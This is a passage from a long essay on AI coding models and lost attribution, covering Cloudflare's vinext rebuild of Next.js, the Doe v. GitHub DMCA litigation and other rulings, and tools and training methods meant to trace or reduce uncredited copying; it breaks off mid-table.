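Faulkner's project rebuilt Next.js, a popular framework for building websites that the hosting company Vercel develops and publishes under the MIT licence. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* explains that Vercel's competitor Cloudflare wanted its own version because Next.js produces its output in an undocumented format designed for Vercel's servers, which makes it awkward to run anywhere else. Faulkner had Claude rebuild the framework's functions on top of Vite, an independent open-source build tool. The result, called vinext, covered 94% of the Next.js 16 interface when Cloudflare announced it in February 2026.

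Nobody claimed that this was a clean-room rewrite. Faulkner writes that the Next.js interface is "all over the training data", and that the model sometimes looked at Next.js internals to track down a bug. His team also ported tests directly from the Next.js test suite. The MIT licence allows all of this, as long as copied code keeps its notice.

Unlike Blanchard, Faulkner had nothing to gain from distancing the new code from the old. The ported tests carry attribution in the code, and the announcement thanks the Next.js team, saying that vinext wouldn't exist without the standard they set. So a person directing a rewrite can credit its source with almost no effort. But the thanks are in a blog post, which a developer who installs vinext a year later may never see.

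Opinions differ on how much credit the AI deserves. The core of Next.js has about 194,000 lines and vinext had about 67,000, but vinext omits old features and relies on Vite for much of the hard work. InfoQ (2026) quotes a commenter who called "human-built Vite" the real achievement. The rapid rewrite also introduced security vulnerabilities. Bleasel notes that in the first week, Vercel reported seven and the security company Hacktron found 24, one of which leaked sessions between requests.

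Cloudflare has continued with the project anyway. Cloudflare's *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) announced vinext 1.0 in September as ready for production. Cloudflare's documentation now recommends vinext as the default way to run Next.js applications on its Workers service. According to Bleasel, agents follow the development version of Next.js every day so that vinext can keep up. Vercel's developers therefore still do much of the design work for a competitor's product.

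### Hiding the tests

Cloudflare's rebuild worried other developers because it relied heavily on material that good projects publish. Another commenter quoted by InfoQ said that the better you document your work, the easier it is for someone to clone it.

Within about a day of the announcement, the developers of tldraw, a drawing library, opened an issue proposing to move their tests to a private repository. tldraw isn't strictly open source, because commercial users need a paid licence to run it in production. Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, first reported the proposal as a serious response to Cloudflare, then corrected himself after a tldraw maintainer explained that it was mostly a joke. A companion issue, which suggested translating the source code into Traditional Chinese to confuse AI agents, was perhaps a sign that the proposal wasn't serious.

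The maintainer left the tests where they were. He said moving them would slow development, and he thought tldraw's value lay in its ability to make good new product decisions. The idea does have a precedent. The developers of the SQLite database publish its core tests but keep the most thorough suite, TH3, private and sell access to it.

Private tests would slow a rewrite without preventing it. An agent can run the original program and record what it returns, as Claude did with old versions of chardet. Hiding tests also makes contributing harder for outsiders, who need them to check their changes.

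### Whether anything was lost

Some developers think the worry is misplaced, because permissively licensed code was always free to copy. Malte Ubl of Vercel pointed out that Cloudflare could have forked Next.js (made its own copy and developed it separately) at any time. Bleasel builds on this and argues that the value of open source lies in readers' trust, the freedom to fix the code yourself, the community, paid hosting and the people who understand the problem. Anthropic bought Bun, an MIT-licensed project without revenue, when it could have copied the code for free. Bleasel takes this as a sign that the company was paying for the people.

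The purchase is good evidence that a project offers more than its code. As an answer to the loss of credit, however, the argument overlooks that the MIT license allows copying only if the copyright notice is kept. If Cloudflare had forked Next.js, every copy would have had to include Vercel's notice. A rebuild that reuses none of the original text doesn't have to include it, even if the notice was all the original authors asked for.

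A company could always have hired programmers to rebuild Next.js, but The Pragmatic Engineer estimates that AI made the job at least a hundred times faster. People who would never have funded years of work to escape a licence or avoid giving credit may well spend a week and a thousand dollars on it.

In November 2026, the developers of Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's newer Macs, complained that people had taken unfinished code from developers' personal copies and published it without attribution, or had "lazily rewritten" it with a language model to hide where it came from. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes their statement. The project had used the MIT licence so that other operating systems could share its work, and it is now moving all its code to the GPL.

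Their statement says that the MIT licence explicitly allows what happened. The licence does allow the commercial reuse, but publishing copied code, or a light rewrite that follows it closely, without the original notice breaks the licence's one condition. The GPL would make copying easier to spot, because it requires the source of modified versions to be public, but it would do little against a rewrite as thorough as chardet's. If Fontana is right, the LGPL did not bind that new version, and the GPL would not have kept Pilgrim's name on it either.

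## What the law gives an uncredited author

A licence can set conditions only on uses that the law would otherwise forbid. People need permission to copy an author's code, so the author can require them to keep the copyright notice. Nobody needs permission to use a method, so neither the MIT licence nor the GPL can make anyone give credit for one.

### Which parts of a program copyright protects

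US copyright law doesn't protect ideas, systems or methods of operation. The rule goes back to Baker v. Selden, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case about bookkeeping. Charles Selden's book presented a system that showed the accounts of a whole day, week or month on one page or two facing pages. Baker's forms gave the same results, but with "a different arrangement of the columns" and different headings, according to the opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *What is Protected?* They were roughly like a Type IV clone, which does the same thing as the original function with different code. The court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation and left everyone free to use the system.

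To decide whether one program infringes the copyright in another, many US courts use a test from Computer Associates v. Altai (1992). The judge describes the original program at several levels, from individual lines up to its overall purpose, and sets aside whatever copyright doesn't protect, including ideas, steps that efficiency dictates, requirements of the hardware or of other programs, and public-domain material. The judge then compares only what remains with the other program. In that case, about 30% of an Altai program was code that one of its programmers had copied from his former employer, Computer Associates. When Altai found out, it had other programmers write a replacement without using the old code. The courts awarded damages for the first version but none for the second.

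This test gives very different results for the four kinds of output from the first section. If a model reproduces a parser of several hundred lines, most of the author's choices survive the filtering and the copying is obvious. The one-line remainder check for `isEven` leaves nothing to compare, because there are hardly any other sensible ways to write it.

Renaming the variables in a copied parser leaves the order and structure of its statements intact. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *17.15 Copyright Interests* defines a derivative work as one that recasts, transforms or adapts an earlier work. The original author keeps the rights in whatever the new work copied or derived from the old one. Further edits shrink the author's claim to the parts that remain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers it settled that a work is derivative only if it is substantially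 similar to the earlier one in both ideas and expression. It wrote this about a dispute over software that works with Oracle's products. On that view, a rebuild that offers the same interface through different code is probably not derivative, except for any parts it copied.

Copyright mostly does not cover functional memorization. An author who sues has to prove copying, which a reference model can help with, and must also show that the copied part was expression. Functional memorization by definition preserves little of the original text, so a model can reproduce behaviour demonstrably learned from one author's function without infringing that author's copyright.

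The commission rates for the three Bulgarian cities are a harder case, because somebody invented them. In CDN v. Kapes (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a guide's estimated prices for collectible coins were original enough for copyright protection. SoftUni could make the same argument about its twelve rates. A defendant would reply that the rates are part of the method the program carries out, and it is unclear who would win.

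Only a patent gives a bare idea comparable protection. The inventor has to apply and pay for one, and in the US loses the chance a year after publishing the idea. Lin, Trivedi and Sun therefore have no legal claim to a citation when a model reproduces their method for detecting guesses.

US law also gives authors no general right to be named. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, requires a right to claim authorship, and German and French law provide one. The US gives such a right only for some works of visual art. In Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox (2003), the Supreme Court ruled that trademark law did not require a company selling an edited television series, whose copyright had expired, to name the original producer. A US programmer who wants credit therefore has to rely on the licence, or on a law written for another purpose.

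### Why the programmers sued over removed notices

Most open-source authors would find it difficult to sue for infringement, even when the copying is plain, because they must first register their copyright in any US work, and few programmers do. Section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law against digital piracy, is easier to use because courts have generally not required registration for claims under it.

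Section 1202 protects copyright management information (CMI), eight categories of information that identify a work, its author or its rights holder (Troutman, 2025). The header of an MIT-licensed file can contain several of them, including the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms of use. Section 1202(b) forbids people to "intentionally remove or alter" CMI without authority, or to distribute copies knowing that somebody has removed it. They violate it only if they also know, or have good reason to know, that this will help someone infringe copyright or hide an infringement (Contreras, 2026, slides).

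Damages are $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. In their original complaint, the programmers assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one unlawful output. They counted the missing name, notice and licence terms as three violations, which makes 3.6 million violations and at least $9 billion in damages. The calculation is hypothetical, but it explains why both sides fought so hard over a provision about notices.

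### Doe v. GitHub, 2022 to 2026

The programmers anonymously sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI in a California federal court in November 2022. The Verge Today counted 22 claims. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed most of them in May 2023, including fraud, interference with contracts and false designation of origin, according to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*. He did not let the programmers seek damages for Copilot reproducing their code because they had not yet shown it doing so. They then amended the complaint to add examples.

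The examples caused a new problem because Copilot had changed the code slightly. In a filing republished by HackerNoon (2023), OpenAI argued that to get even these modified copies, the programmers had to enter "very specific and substantial portions" of their own source code. In January 2024, Tigar dismissed the section 1202(b) claims, holding that the output has to be identical to the original, and in April he declined to reconsider.

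The programmers tried again, citing research on how often models memorize text. Tigar noted that the same research found Copilot rarely emits memorized code in benign situations, and mostly does so when the prompt contains a long excerpt. In June 2024 he dismissed the DMCA claim for good. His caution about ordinary use was reasonable given the evidence then, but some 2026 models copy at much higher rates, which would make the programmers' allegation easier to support now.

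Other judges had disagreed with the rule that only identical copies count, so Tigar allowed an appeal on that point before the rest of the case continued. This was one of the first questions about AI that a district court had sent to an appeals court mid-case, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Three judges heard the appeal in February 2026. Courthouse News reported that they doubted whether the programmers had suffered any injury.

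The Ninth Circuit published its decision on September 16, 2026. The companies had argued that the programmers lacked standing, the personal stake a person needs to bring a case in federal court. The judges sided with the programmers on injury, finding it enough that they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. An author therefore doesn't have to wait to sue until a stranger has received the code without a notice.

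The programmers lost on the meaning of "remove or alter". The judges held that Copilot, as the programmers had described it, produces a new work that never had a notice, rather than taking a notice off an existing copy. That description of the model is technically accurate, since no file with Haverbeke's name in it is open when Codex completes `isEven`.

### What became of the identical-copy rule

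Tigar had asked the appeals court whether section 1202(b) applies only to identical copies. On appeal, the companies no longer defended that rule as an absolute requirement. They called it a straw man and argued that the law is violated only if someone removed the information from an existing work. The programmers replied that this conceded the only issue on appeal.

The judges did not require an identical copy, but their test was no easier for the programmers to meet. *Doe v. Github* (2026), by CCIA, a trade association that supported GitHub in court, quotes the central passage. An author has to allege facts that show removal or alteration of copyright management information (CMI), and it isn't enough that "a similar or derivative work does not include the CMI". CCIA adds that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal, so a few edits do not protect a person who deletes a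 notice.

Evidence of that kind works well against a human copier. If someone's file matches Haverbeke's solution line by line and lacks only the notice, the obvious explanation is that the person left it out. But a model may have learned the function from copies that had already lost the notice, so even an exact copy from Copilot is weak evidence that anyone removed the notice at the output stage.

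Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, had proposed that courts hold developers of language models liable for outputs that exactly match training data, when the removal of copyright information is clear and the developer could technically have avoided it. Bersh wanted to narrow section 1202 so that courts would decide the main copyright questions about AI directly. But the proposal would still have given authors a claim when a model reproduced their function word for word without a notice, while the Ninth Circuit's test seems to require more.

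### The arguments for and against a wider reading

The programmers' side pointed out that Section 1202 doesn't contain the word "identical". STM, an association of scientific publishers, joined the Authors Guild and two other publishers' groups, and they argued in a brief that the identical-copy requirement conflicts with the law's plain language, its purpose and international treaties. They warned that small changes could defeat the protection, since text is easy to alter slightly. The programmers also denied that they wanted a new right to credit. They said the companies had copied existing works and stripped the information from them.

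Models often rename a variable or rearrange a line when they reproduce code, and the author loses credit whether or not they do. This is a strong argument against a rule that requires identical code. It is weaker against the Ninth Circuit's test, which depends on what happened to the notice rather than how closely the code matches.

On the other side, EFF (2025) noted that the programmers had not claimed the new code infringed their copyright, and opposed using section 1202 to create a right of attribution that applies even without infringement. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) argued in a brief that the identical-copy rule keeps the law tied to infringement and limits abusive claims. CCIA feared that any output resembling existing code could lead to a suit, and that ordinary people who transform and share digital content would also be at risk.

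Some authors also supported the companies. Authors Alliance (2025), which represents authors who want their work to be widely read, argued that section 1202(b) covers exact copies or large excerpts but not new adaptations. On the day of the decision, EFF called it "a big win" for internet users and programmers (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*).

The Type IV clones from the first section illustrate EFF's concern. If section 1202 required credit for them, a programmer who wrote a date parser resembling an earlier one could owe thousands of dollars per copy for leaving out the earlier author's name, even though the code infringes no copyright. However, most of the groups' examples concern people who write new code. A model that reproduces a library function nearly verbatim is a different case, and the natural claim would be copyright infringement,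 if the author has registered the copyright.

### Removing notices before training

The programmers had a second theory, which doesn't depend on the output at all. They argued that the companies removed CMI from the code when they prepared it for training. The Ninth Circuit declined to consider this because the programmers had forfeited it. They had not given the court sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*

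This theory fits the facts of training much better. A model has no notice to remove while it writes, but people who clean a dataset may delete notices on purpose, as Huang and colleagues did. Nobody outside the companies knows whether notices were deleted from the Codex data in the same way, and an author would need access to the companies' records to find out.

An author would still face at least two obstacles. First, the author must show harm, and a notice deleted inside a company's dataset may never affect anyone outside. A New York judge dismissed the news site Raw Story's case against OpenAI for this reason in November 2024. Second, the author must show that whoever removed the notice knew or should have known that this would help or hide an infringement. In Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by book authors, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in June 2025 that Meta's training was fair use, the US exception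 that permits some copying without permission. There was then no infringement to hide, so the authors also lost their CMI claim.

Other courts have let such claims proceed or left the door open. In December 2025, a New York judge found that claims against OpenAI for intentionally removing CMI can survive an early motion to dismiss, as Sookman, in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, reports. A California judge dismissed an artist's claim that Meta had removed CMI from art used for training, but gave the artist a chance to fix it, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*

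A day after the GitHub decision came out, Anthropic cited it in a case over 499 song lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026). The music publishers in that case accuse Anthropic of ordinary infringement as well as DMCA violations, so they would still have the infringement claim if the ruling defeated the DMCA claim. The programmers in the GitHub case did not claim infringement.

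### The claims that remain

The two remaining claims in Doe v. GitHub, both for breach of contract, return to Tigar's court. One alleges that the companies broke the open-source licences, and the other that GitHub broke its own policies for users by selling their licensed code. Tigar had already found that the programmers adequately stated a contract claim and declined to reconsider the issue, Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed* reported in 2024.

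The programmers had fourteen days after the decision to ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing, unless the court extended the deadline. No one seems to have reported such a request. If they didn't make one, they have until December 15, 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

A contract claim suits the programmers' complaint because the licence contains a promise to keep the author's name. Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008) is a good precedent for taking that promise seriously. Robert Jacobsen managed a free program for controlling model trains, and a commercial competitor copied some of its files without the authors' names and notices. A federal appeals court ruled that the licence's attribution terms were conditions of the permission to copy, so someone who ignored them could be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. The court also recognized that people who give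 software away can benefit economically from being credited.

But Jacobsen's competitor had copied actual files and needed the licence to do so. The AI companies can argue that training is fair use, which requires no permission, and that they never accepted the programmers' licence terms. GitHub can also argue that its users agreed to its terms of service when they uploaded the code. If the programmers overcome these arguments, they still have to put a dollar value on the missing credit, because section 1202's fixed damages don't apply to contract claims.

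### Whether anyone owns the generated code

The law is also uncertain about who, if anyone, owns the copyright in the new code. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Stephen Thaler had named a machine as the sole author of an image, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a person plans a program, prompts an agent and edits the result. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give a person enough control to be the author. The person can own the copyright in the parts they wrote, their creative changes, and the way they selected and arranged the material.

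Nobody can license code that nobody owns. Other people can copy it without permission, so neither copyleft nor a demand to keep a notice binds them. This was Blanchard's reason for moving chardet 7 to a licence that doesn't require attribution. Someone who directs an agent may therefore have no better claim to credit for the generated parts than the programmers whose code the model learned from.

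However, generated code is not necessarily free to use. If it contains a substantial part of Davis's sparse-matrix library, that part still belongs to Davis and is still covered by the LGPL.

Companies have begun documenting what their engineers contributed, keeping people involved in high-value projects and relying more on trade secrets, according to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*. The documentation may also show which existing projects the engineers gave a coding agent, which would help an author who suspects the agent rewrote their code.

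### The Munich ruling on song lyrics

German law has been more favourable to authors on one point. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, in a case against OpenAI. The case concerned nine well-known German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in large part in response to simple prompts.

The judges held that the model's parameters contained copies of the lyrics because a user could get the text back out, even though it existed only as probabilities. They also rejected OpenAI's reliance on the exception for text and data mining, which permits copying works to analyse them, because memorizing a work goes beyond analysing it. They held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rather than the users who typed the prompts. OpenAI appealed.

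On this reasoning, a model that can write out most of a project from memory holds a copy of it. The author could object to the model itself without identifying a particular output. The GPL might then apply to distributing a model that has memorized GPL code. But a court would need evidence for each work, and most projects in a training set leave no recoverable text. In the same month, an English judge reached a different result in Getty Images v. Stability AI, finding that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, because it did not store them.

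The Munich ruling helped less with credit. GEMA also claimed that ChatGPT violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, but the judges rejected that part of the case.

### Licences that would reach the model

Some legal scholars want to settle the matter in the code's licence. The Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which SecurityLab, a Russian security news site, described in June 2026, would treat a model trained on the covered code as a derivative work and require its developer to disclose the model's architecture and training data. The scholars also want to discourage "open washing", where a company publishes a model's weights or part of its documentation and calls the model open, but keeps the training data secret.

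Disclosure would let authors check whether their code was in the training data, and let others build tools to search it, as StarCoder's developers did voluntarily. It would not credit them in any output.

The proposal has the same weakness as the existing licences. Its proponents think it is compatible with current copyright law, but only if training on the code is not fair use. If training is fair use, developers don't need a licence and can ignore its conditions. Developers could also leave the code out, since datasets such as The Stack already sort files by licence. That would suit authors who don't want their code in a model, but not those who would allow it in return for credit.

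## Tools that try to restore the credit

A model's output doesn't record its sources, so a programmer who wants to credit the original author needs another way to identify them. Some tools search for the source after the model has written the code. Others change the training so that the model copies less, which may reduce uncredited copying but doesn't identify the authors.

### Matching output against public code

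The best-known tool is part of Copilot. In June 2022 GitHub gave users a filter that blocks suggestions if 150 or more characters, ignoring spaces, match public code (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). The filter prevents copying but doesn't credit the author. GitHub then began testing code references, which show the suggestion with a list of the repositories where the same code appears and their licences (GitHub, 2023).

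Both options rely on the same search. Copilot looks for the suggestion, together with about 150 characters of surrounding code, in an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The search must finish in 10 to 20 milliseconds. Haverbeke's `isEven` has 112 characters without spaces, too few to reach the 2022 threshold on its own, but Codex also reproduced the book's test lines, which would take the total past 150.

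A reference gives a link and a licence, but not an author. GitHub's example is FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise in printing numbers and replacing some with words. After the user accepts Copilot's solution, a log lists two matching files, one under the GPL and one with no detected licence. The log doesn't show which file is older, or whether either is the original. To give credit, the user has to open the log, follow a link and copy the notice, if the repository has one.

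Companies have a contractual reason to make the effort, because GitHub's promise to protect business customers against legal claims covers code they use with references only if they comply with the cited licences.

The index covers only code published on GitHub and can be several months out of date. Copilot also doesn't check suggestions that the user has edited. GitHub promises to block near matches as well as exact ones but doesn't define a near match. Tim Davis had the filter switched on when Copilot reproduced his sparse-matrix code in October 2022, according to the post cited in *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024). Copilot's inventor replied that the code was "similar, but different". If so, a few small differences may have been enough to get it past the filter.

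By mid-2026, the protection that GitHub offered depended on the product:

| Where Copilot writes the code | What the Block setting does | Where the reference appears |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions in the editor | Hides matching code | In a log, once the user accepts the suggestion |
| Chat | Hides matching code | Behind a link in the answer |
| Cloud agent, which works on its own | Doesn't block matches | In the log of the agent's session |
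| Command-line tool | May let matches through | Not among the products with references |
| Spark, which builds web apps | May let matches through | Nowhere |

Attribution is least protected in the products that write the most code at a time. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* announced references for the cloud agent only in February 2026. According to GitHub's *Application card*, when this agent commits its work, Git records Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author. The commit message links to the session log, so a reader may eventually reach the original author's name by following that link, finding the reference and opening the repository.

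*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) searches the web instead of a fixed index. It uses a language model with web access to look for pages containing code like Copilot's output, then compares the code on each page with that output, discards weak matches and looks up the licence. For 100 tasks from real projects, the search returned 263 links. Human judges considered only 14 of them highly relevant, and those covered 11 tasks. When the comparison was strict, nearly all the remaining links were good, but the tool usually found nothing.

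For another set of tasks, the tool found a licence for 109 of 278 links and got six of those licences wrong. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials with no clear licence for the code. Bifolco and colleagues stress that the tool measures how similar code is, not where it came from. It also can't recognize pages whose code came from a model, so it could credit someone who had published a chatbot's answer.

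### Asking the model for the licence

Models sometimes memorize licence headers along with code, so a user could ask the model for the licence. Xu and colleagues tested how well this works.

The researchers first needed a way to distinguish copying from coincidental similarity. They had WizardCoder, an open model, complete 10,000 functions from its training data and 10,000 it had never seen. Some of the unseen functions came out nearly identical to the originals, so similarity alone could not establish copying. They therefore counted an output as a copy only if the original function had more than ten lines and several branches, the similarity exceeded 0.6, and at least one comment was identical. This left 24 copies, all from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then examined 33 further cases and, on average, ruled out independent creation in 32.

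The test uses 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files with a licence in the header. A model receives everything before the function's body and writes the rest. If the result counts as a copy, the model is then asked for the licence.

Thirteen of the fourteen models produced at least one copy, and the three best at programming copied 0.9% to 2.0% of the functions. GPT-4o named the right licence for 74% of its 47 copies, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did so for none of its 37. The researchers conclude that most models fail to give accurate licence information, but seven of the thirteen named the right licence for more than half of their copies. Results were much worse for copyleft code, where only Claude 3.5 Sonnet named any licence correctly, in two of its five cases. But this finding rests on 25 cases across all the models.

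Even the good scores may come from guessing the most common licence rather than remembering the right one. About 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the test are under Apache 2.0. If the copied functions had a similar mix, a model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would score about 84% on permissive code and zero on copyleft. GPT-4o scored 85% and zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that some companies filter out admissions about copyleft code, but guessing would produce the same pattern.

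A model might remember code but not its licence because the licence header comes before the code. Training therefore teaches the model to predict the code from the licence rather than the licence from the code. Xu and colleagues suggest putting the licence after the code in the training data.

Their test didn't include a question about who wrote the function. A programmer who learns that some code is under Apache 2.0 still doesn't know whose notice to include. In ordinary work, programmers also have no sign that the output is a copy, so they wouldn't know to ask. Nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models, some of which copy much more.

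### Tracing output to the training data

If the training data is public, searching it gives better evidence than the model's memory. OLMoTrace, a tool for the open Olmo models, finds passages of an output that appear verbatim in the data and shows the documents that contain them. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) report in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* that such a search takes 4.5 seconds on average and that doubling the data barely slows it down.

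Renaming a variable defeats an exact search. If a model changes `n` to `num` in Haverbeke's `isEven`, the longest unchanged run is nine tokens, which many unrelated programs will also contain.

Gurioli and colleagues built HybridSourceTracker to handle renaming. A small model converts the code fragment into a list of 1,024 numbers, and is trained to produce similar lists for a fragment and the snippet it came from. A database then finds the 100 snippets with the closest lists, and an older method called Winnowing ranks them.

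Winnowing removes spaces and comments, cuts the remaining text into overlapping runs of five characters and computes a number from each run. From every four neighbouring numbers it keeps the smallest. The numbers it keeps are the snippet's fingerprints. If A and B are the fingerprints of two snippets, then

similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

With winnowing, two files that share any run of eight characters are certain to share a fingerprint, so renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints around it. Winnowing on its own would work for this task, but its search time grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and training sets now contain billions of files.

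In a test with 100,000 snippets, some with names replaced by random strings, the combined tool ranked the true source about as well as Winnowing alone for fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4% better for fragments of 60 tokens or more. A real training set is thousands of times larger and has many more near-identical snippets, which make the true source harder to find.

A tracing tool can identify the source repository only as reliably as the dataset does, and The Stack v2 often records a later copy as the origin. Outsiders cannot run such a tool on the major commercial laboratories' models, because the laboratories keep their training data secret.

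### Permissive data and opt-outs

Developers who worry about copyleft can train only on permissively licensed code. The first version of The Stack kept 6.4 of 102 terabytes, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). That survey also warns that automatic licence detectors produce both false positives and false negatives.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, checked how well filtering training code by repository licence works. They listed 53 language models trained on whole code files and compared the models' publicly available training datasets with a collection of code under strong copyleft licences such as the GPL. Every dataset they examined contained licence inconsistencies, although its developers had filtered it this way.

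Of 514 million files, 38 million (7%) were exact duplicates of files in the copyleft collection. The researchers also examined 171 million comments at the top of files. About 16 million of them (9%) contained a strong copyleft licence, and another 11 million discouraged copying but named no licence.

The duplicates probably overstate the problem, because anyone may include an MIT-licensed file in a GPL project, and the file can then legitimately appear in its original project and the GPL one. The comments are better evidence because they show the copyleft licence in the file itself. A repository can have an MIT LICENSE file and still contain files, copied from elsewhere, with GPL notices.

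Checking each file separately should catch these cases, and the developers of StarCoder 2 did this. When Xu and colleagues ran their licence test, none of that model's 13 copies came from copyleft code, which they think the finer filter may explain. But only 25 of the 435 copies by all the models were copyleft, so even with no filter, a model would produce 13 copies with no copyleft code among them nearly half the time.

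File headers can also be wrong. Hanmongkolchai (2025), in *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique*, notes that people often republish copyrighted work under an incorrect licence. If someone posts GPL code under an MIT header, even a strict filter will accept it.

Even a perfect licence filter would not restore credit, because permissive licences still require the notice and data cleaning often deletes it. The resulting dataset can have few notices left, even though every file requires attribution. Only public-domain code does not require it, and in 2025 Hanmongkolchai knew of no reasonably good model trained on such code alone.

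Authors can sometimes have their code removed from a dataset. The Stack has a tool called "Am I in the Stack" that lets authors check for their code and opt out, though opting out doesn't gain them credit. Removal takes time and doesn't change versions of the dataset that other people have already downloaded, or models already trained on them. It may also miss copies of the code in strangers' repositories. If Haverbeke withdrew his own projects, for example, the answers of people who had worked through his book would remain.

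### Training that memorizes less

Besides textual duplicates, developers could remove semantic ones, as Meeus and colleagues suggest. For the Bulgarian commission rates, this would keep only one of several students' versions. The model would be less likely to learn the table, but it would also lose examples of different ways to write the same thing, and it is unclear how much its programming would suffer.

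Differentially private training limits how much any single example can teach the model. It changes the training step from the first section in two ways:

θ ← θ − η · [(1/B) · Σ clip(∇ℓ(xᵢ, θ)) + noise]

The clip function shortens any correction above a fixed size, and the random noise hides much of what each example still contributes. In return, the method gives a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let M(D) be the model that results from training on D. For any set S of possible models,

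Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. One example can change the probability of any result by a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10, where there is almost no protection.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* reports a test of this method on six open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model extra training on 25 Python projects newer than the models, once normally and once at each of these three settings. They then gave each model 50 tokens from a training file and checked whether any of five attempts reproduced the next 50, exactly or closely.

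Memorization fell sharply even at ε = 10. Models reproduced about 70% less licence text and almost no import lines. Reproduction of control-flow statements such as `if` and `for`, which are more likely to contain an author's own decisions, fell by only about 20%. Memorizing less licence text also has a drawback, since a model that hasn't memorized the notice can't reproduce it with the code.

The measured drawbacks were small. The models solved about as many programming problems as before, and training took no significant extra time or energy, but the models became somewhat worse at predicting unseen code at the two stronger settings. With only six models, the statistical test can detect a difference only if all six change in the same direction, so it could easily miss a moderate loss. The experiment also covered only a short round of extra training on 1,346 files, so it gives little evidence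 about the drawbacks of training a large model this way from the start.

The guarantee also weakens with every copy. If fifty people have published the same function, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(50ε), which is about 148 even at ε = 0.1. Private training therefore protects code best when it appears only once. The method can't credit anyone, because it works by making each author's influence on the model hard to detect.

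### A wall between two models

Hanmongkolchai's "Chinese wall", an older name for a clean room, divides the work between two models. A strong model that may have trained on anything reads the task and writes instructions as code comments, but no code of its own. A weaker model with more carefully chosen training data then writes the code by following the comments.

Hanmongkolchai tried this on 105 Python editing tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro giving the instructions. The table gives the share of single attempts that passed all tests when the tasks had detailed descriptions:

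| Model writing the code | Working alone | Following Gemini's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Comma, trained on openly licensed text | 9% | 21% |
| StarCoder 2 | 35% | 42% |
| Phi-4, from Microsoft | 55% | 69% |

On its own, Gemini scored 58%. The instructions more than doubled Comma's score, but it remained far below Gemini's. Phi-4 beat Gemini, but Microsoft hasn't disclosed its training data, so it is a poor candidate for a role that requires clean training data.

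The wall also lets specific details through. In one task, a function had to check a password for special characters. Gemini's comment gave a string of fourteen symbols as an example, and all three weaker models copied it exactly. If Gemini had memorized the commission rates for Varna, it could pass them on in the same way.

The cleaner model may also have learned the original in training. In a separate trial, Hanmongkolchai asked for the fast inverse square root, a trick famous from the game Quake III, whose code is under the GPL. GPT-4o mini wrote the instructions and mentioned only "a magic number". StarCoder 2 filled in the right one, `0x5F3759DF`, from its training. Its code differed more from Quake's than the code it wrote alone, so splitting the work between two models had changed the wording without removing what StarCoder 2 had learned. Comma, which hadn't learned the trick, produced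 nonsense.

Hanmongkolchai doesn't claim that the result is always legally distinct from the original. Even if it were always distinct, the wall would only help users avoid the duty to give credit. The strong model could have learned the method from somebody's repository, and neither its instructions nor the final code would need to mention that person.

### Logic rebuilt in different code

None of these tools reliably credits an author whose logic a model has rebuilt in different code. Gurioli and colleagues deliberately left such cases out. They argue that a model may rebuild a function by transforming one source or generalizing from many, so there is no single correct answer.

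This is a fair description of most such functions, but not all. The twelve commission rates point to one exercise, and a person could probably find it by searching for the numbers. A tool could similarly collect candidates with similar meaning, run them and the model's output on the same inputs, and sort the ones that behave alike by date. Meeus and colleagues needed two minutes per Python function. At that rate, checking 100 candidates for a single output would take more than three hours, which is far too slow for a code editor but reasonable for an author with a specific suspicion.

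The table compares the tools on the four kinds of output from the first section.

| Tool | Copy of the text | Renamed or lightly edited copy | Different code, same behaviour | Bare idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's references | Link and licence, if long enough | Some near matches | No credit | No credit |
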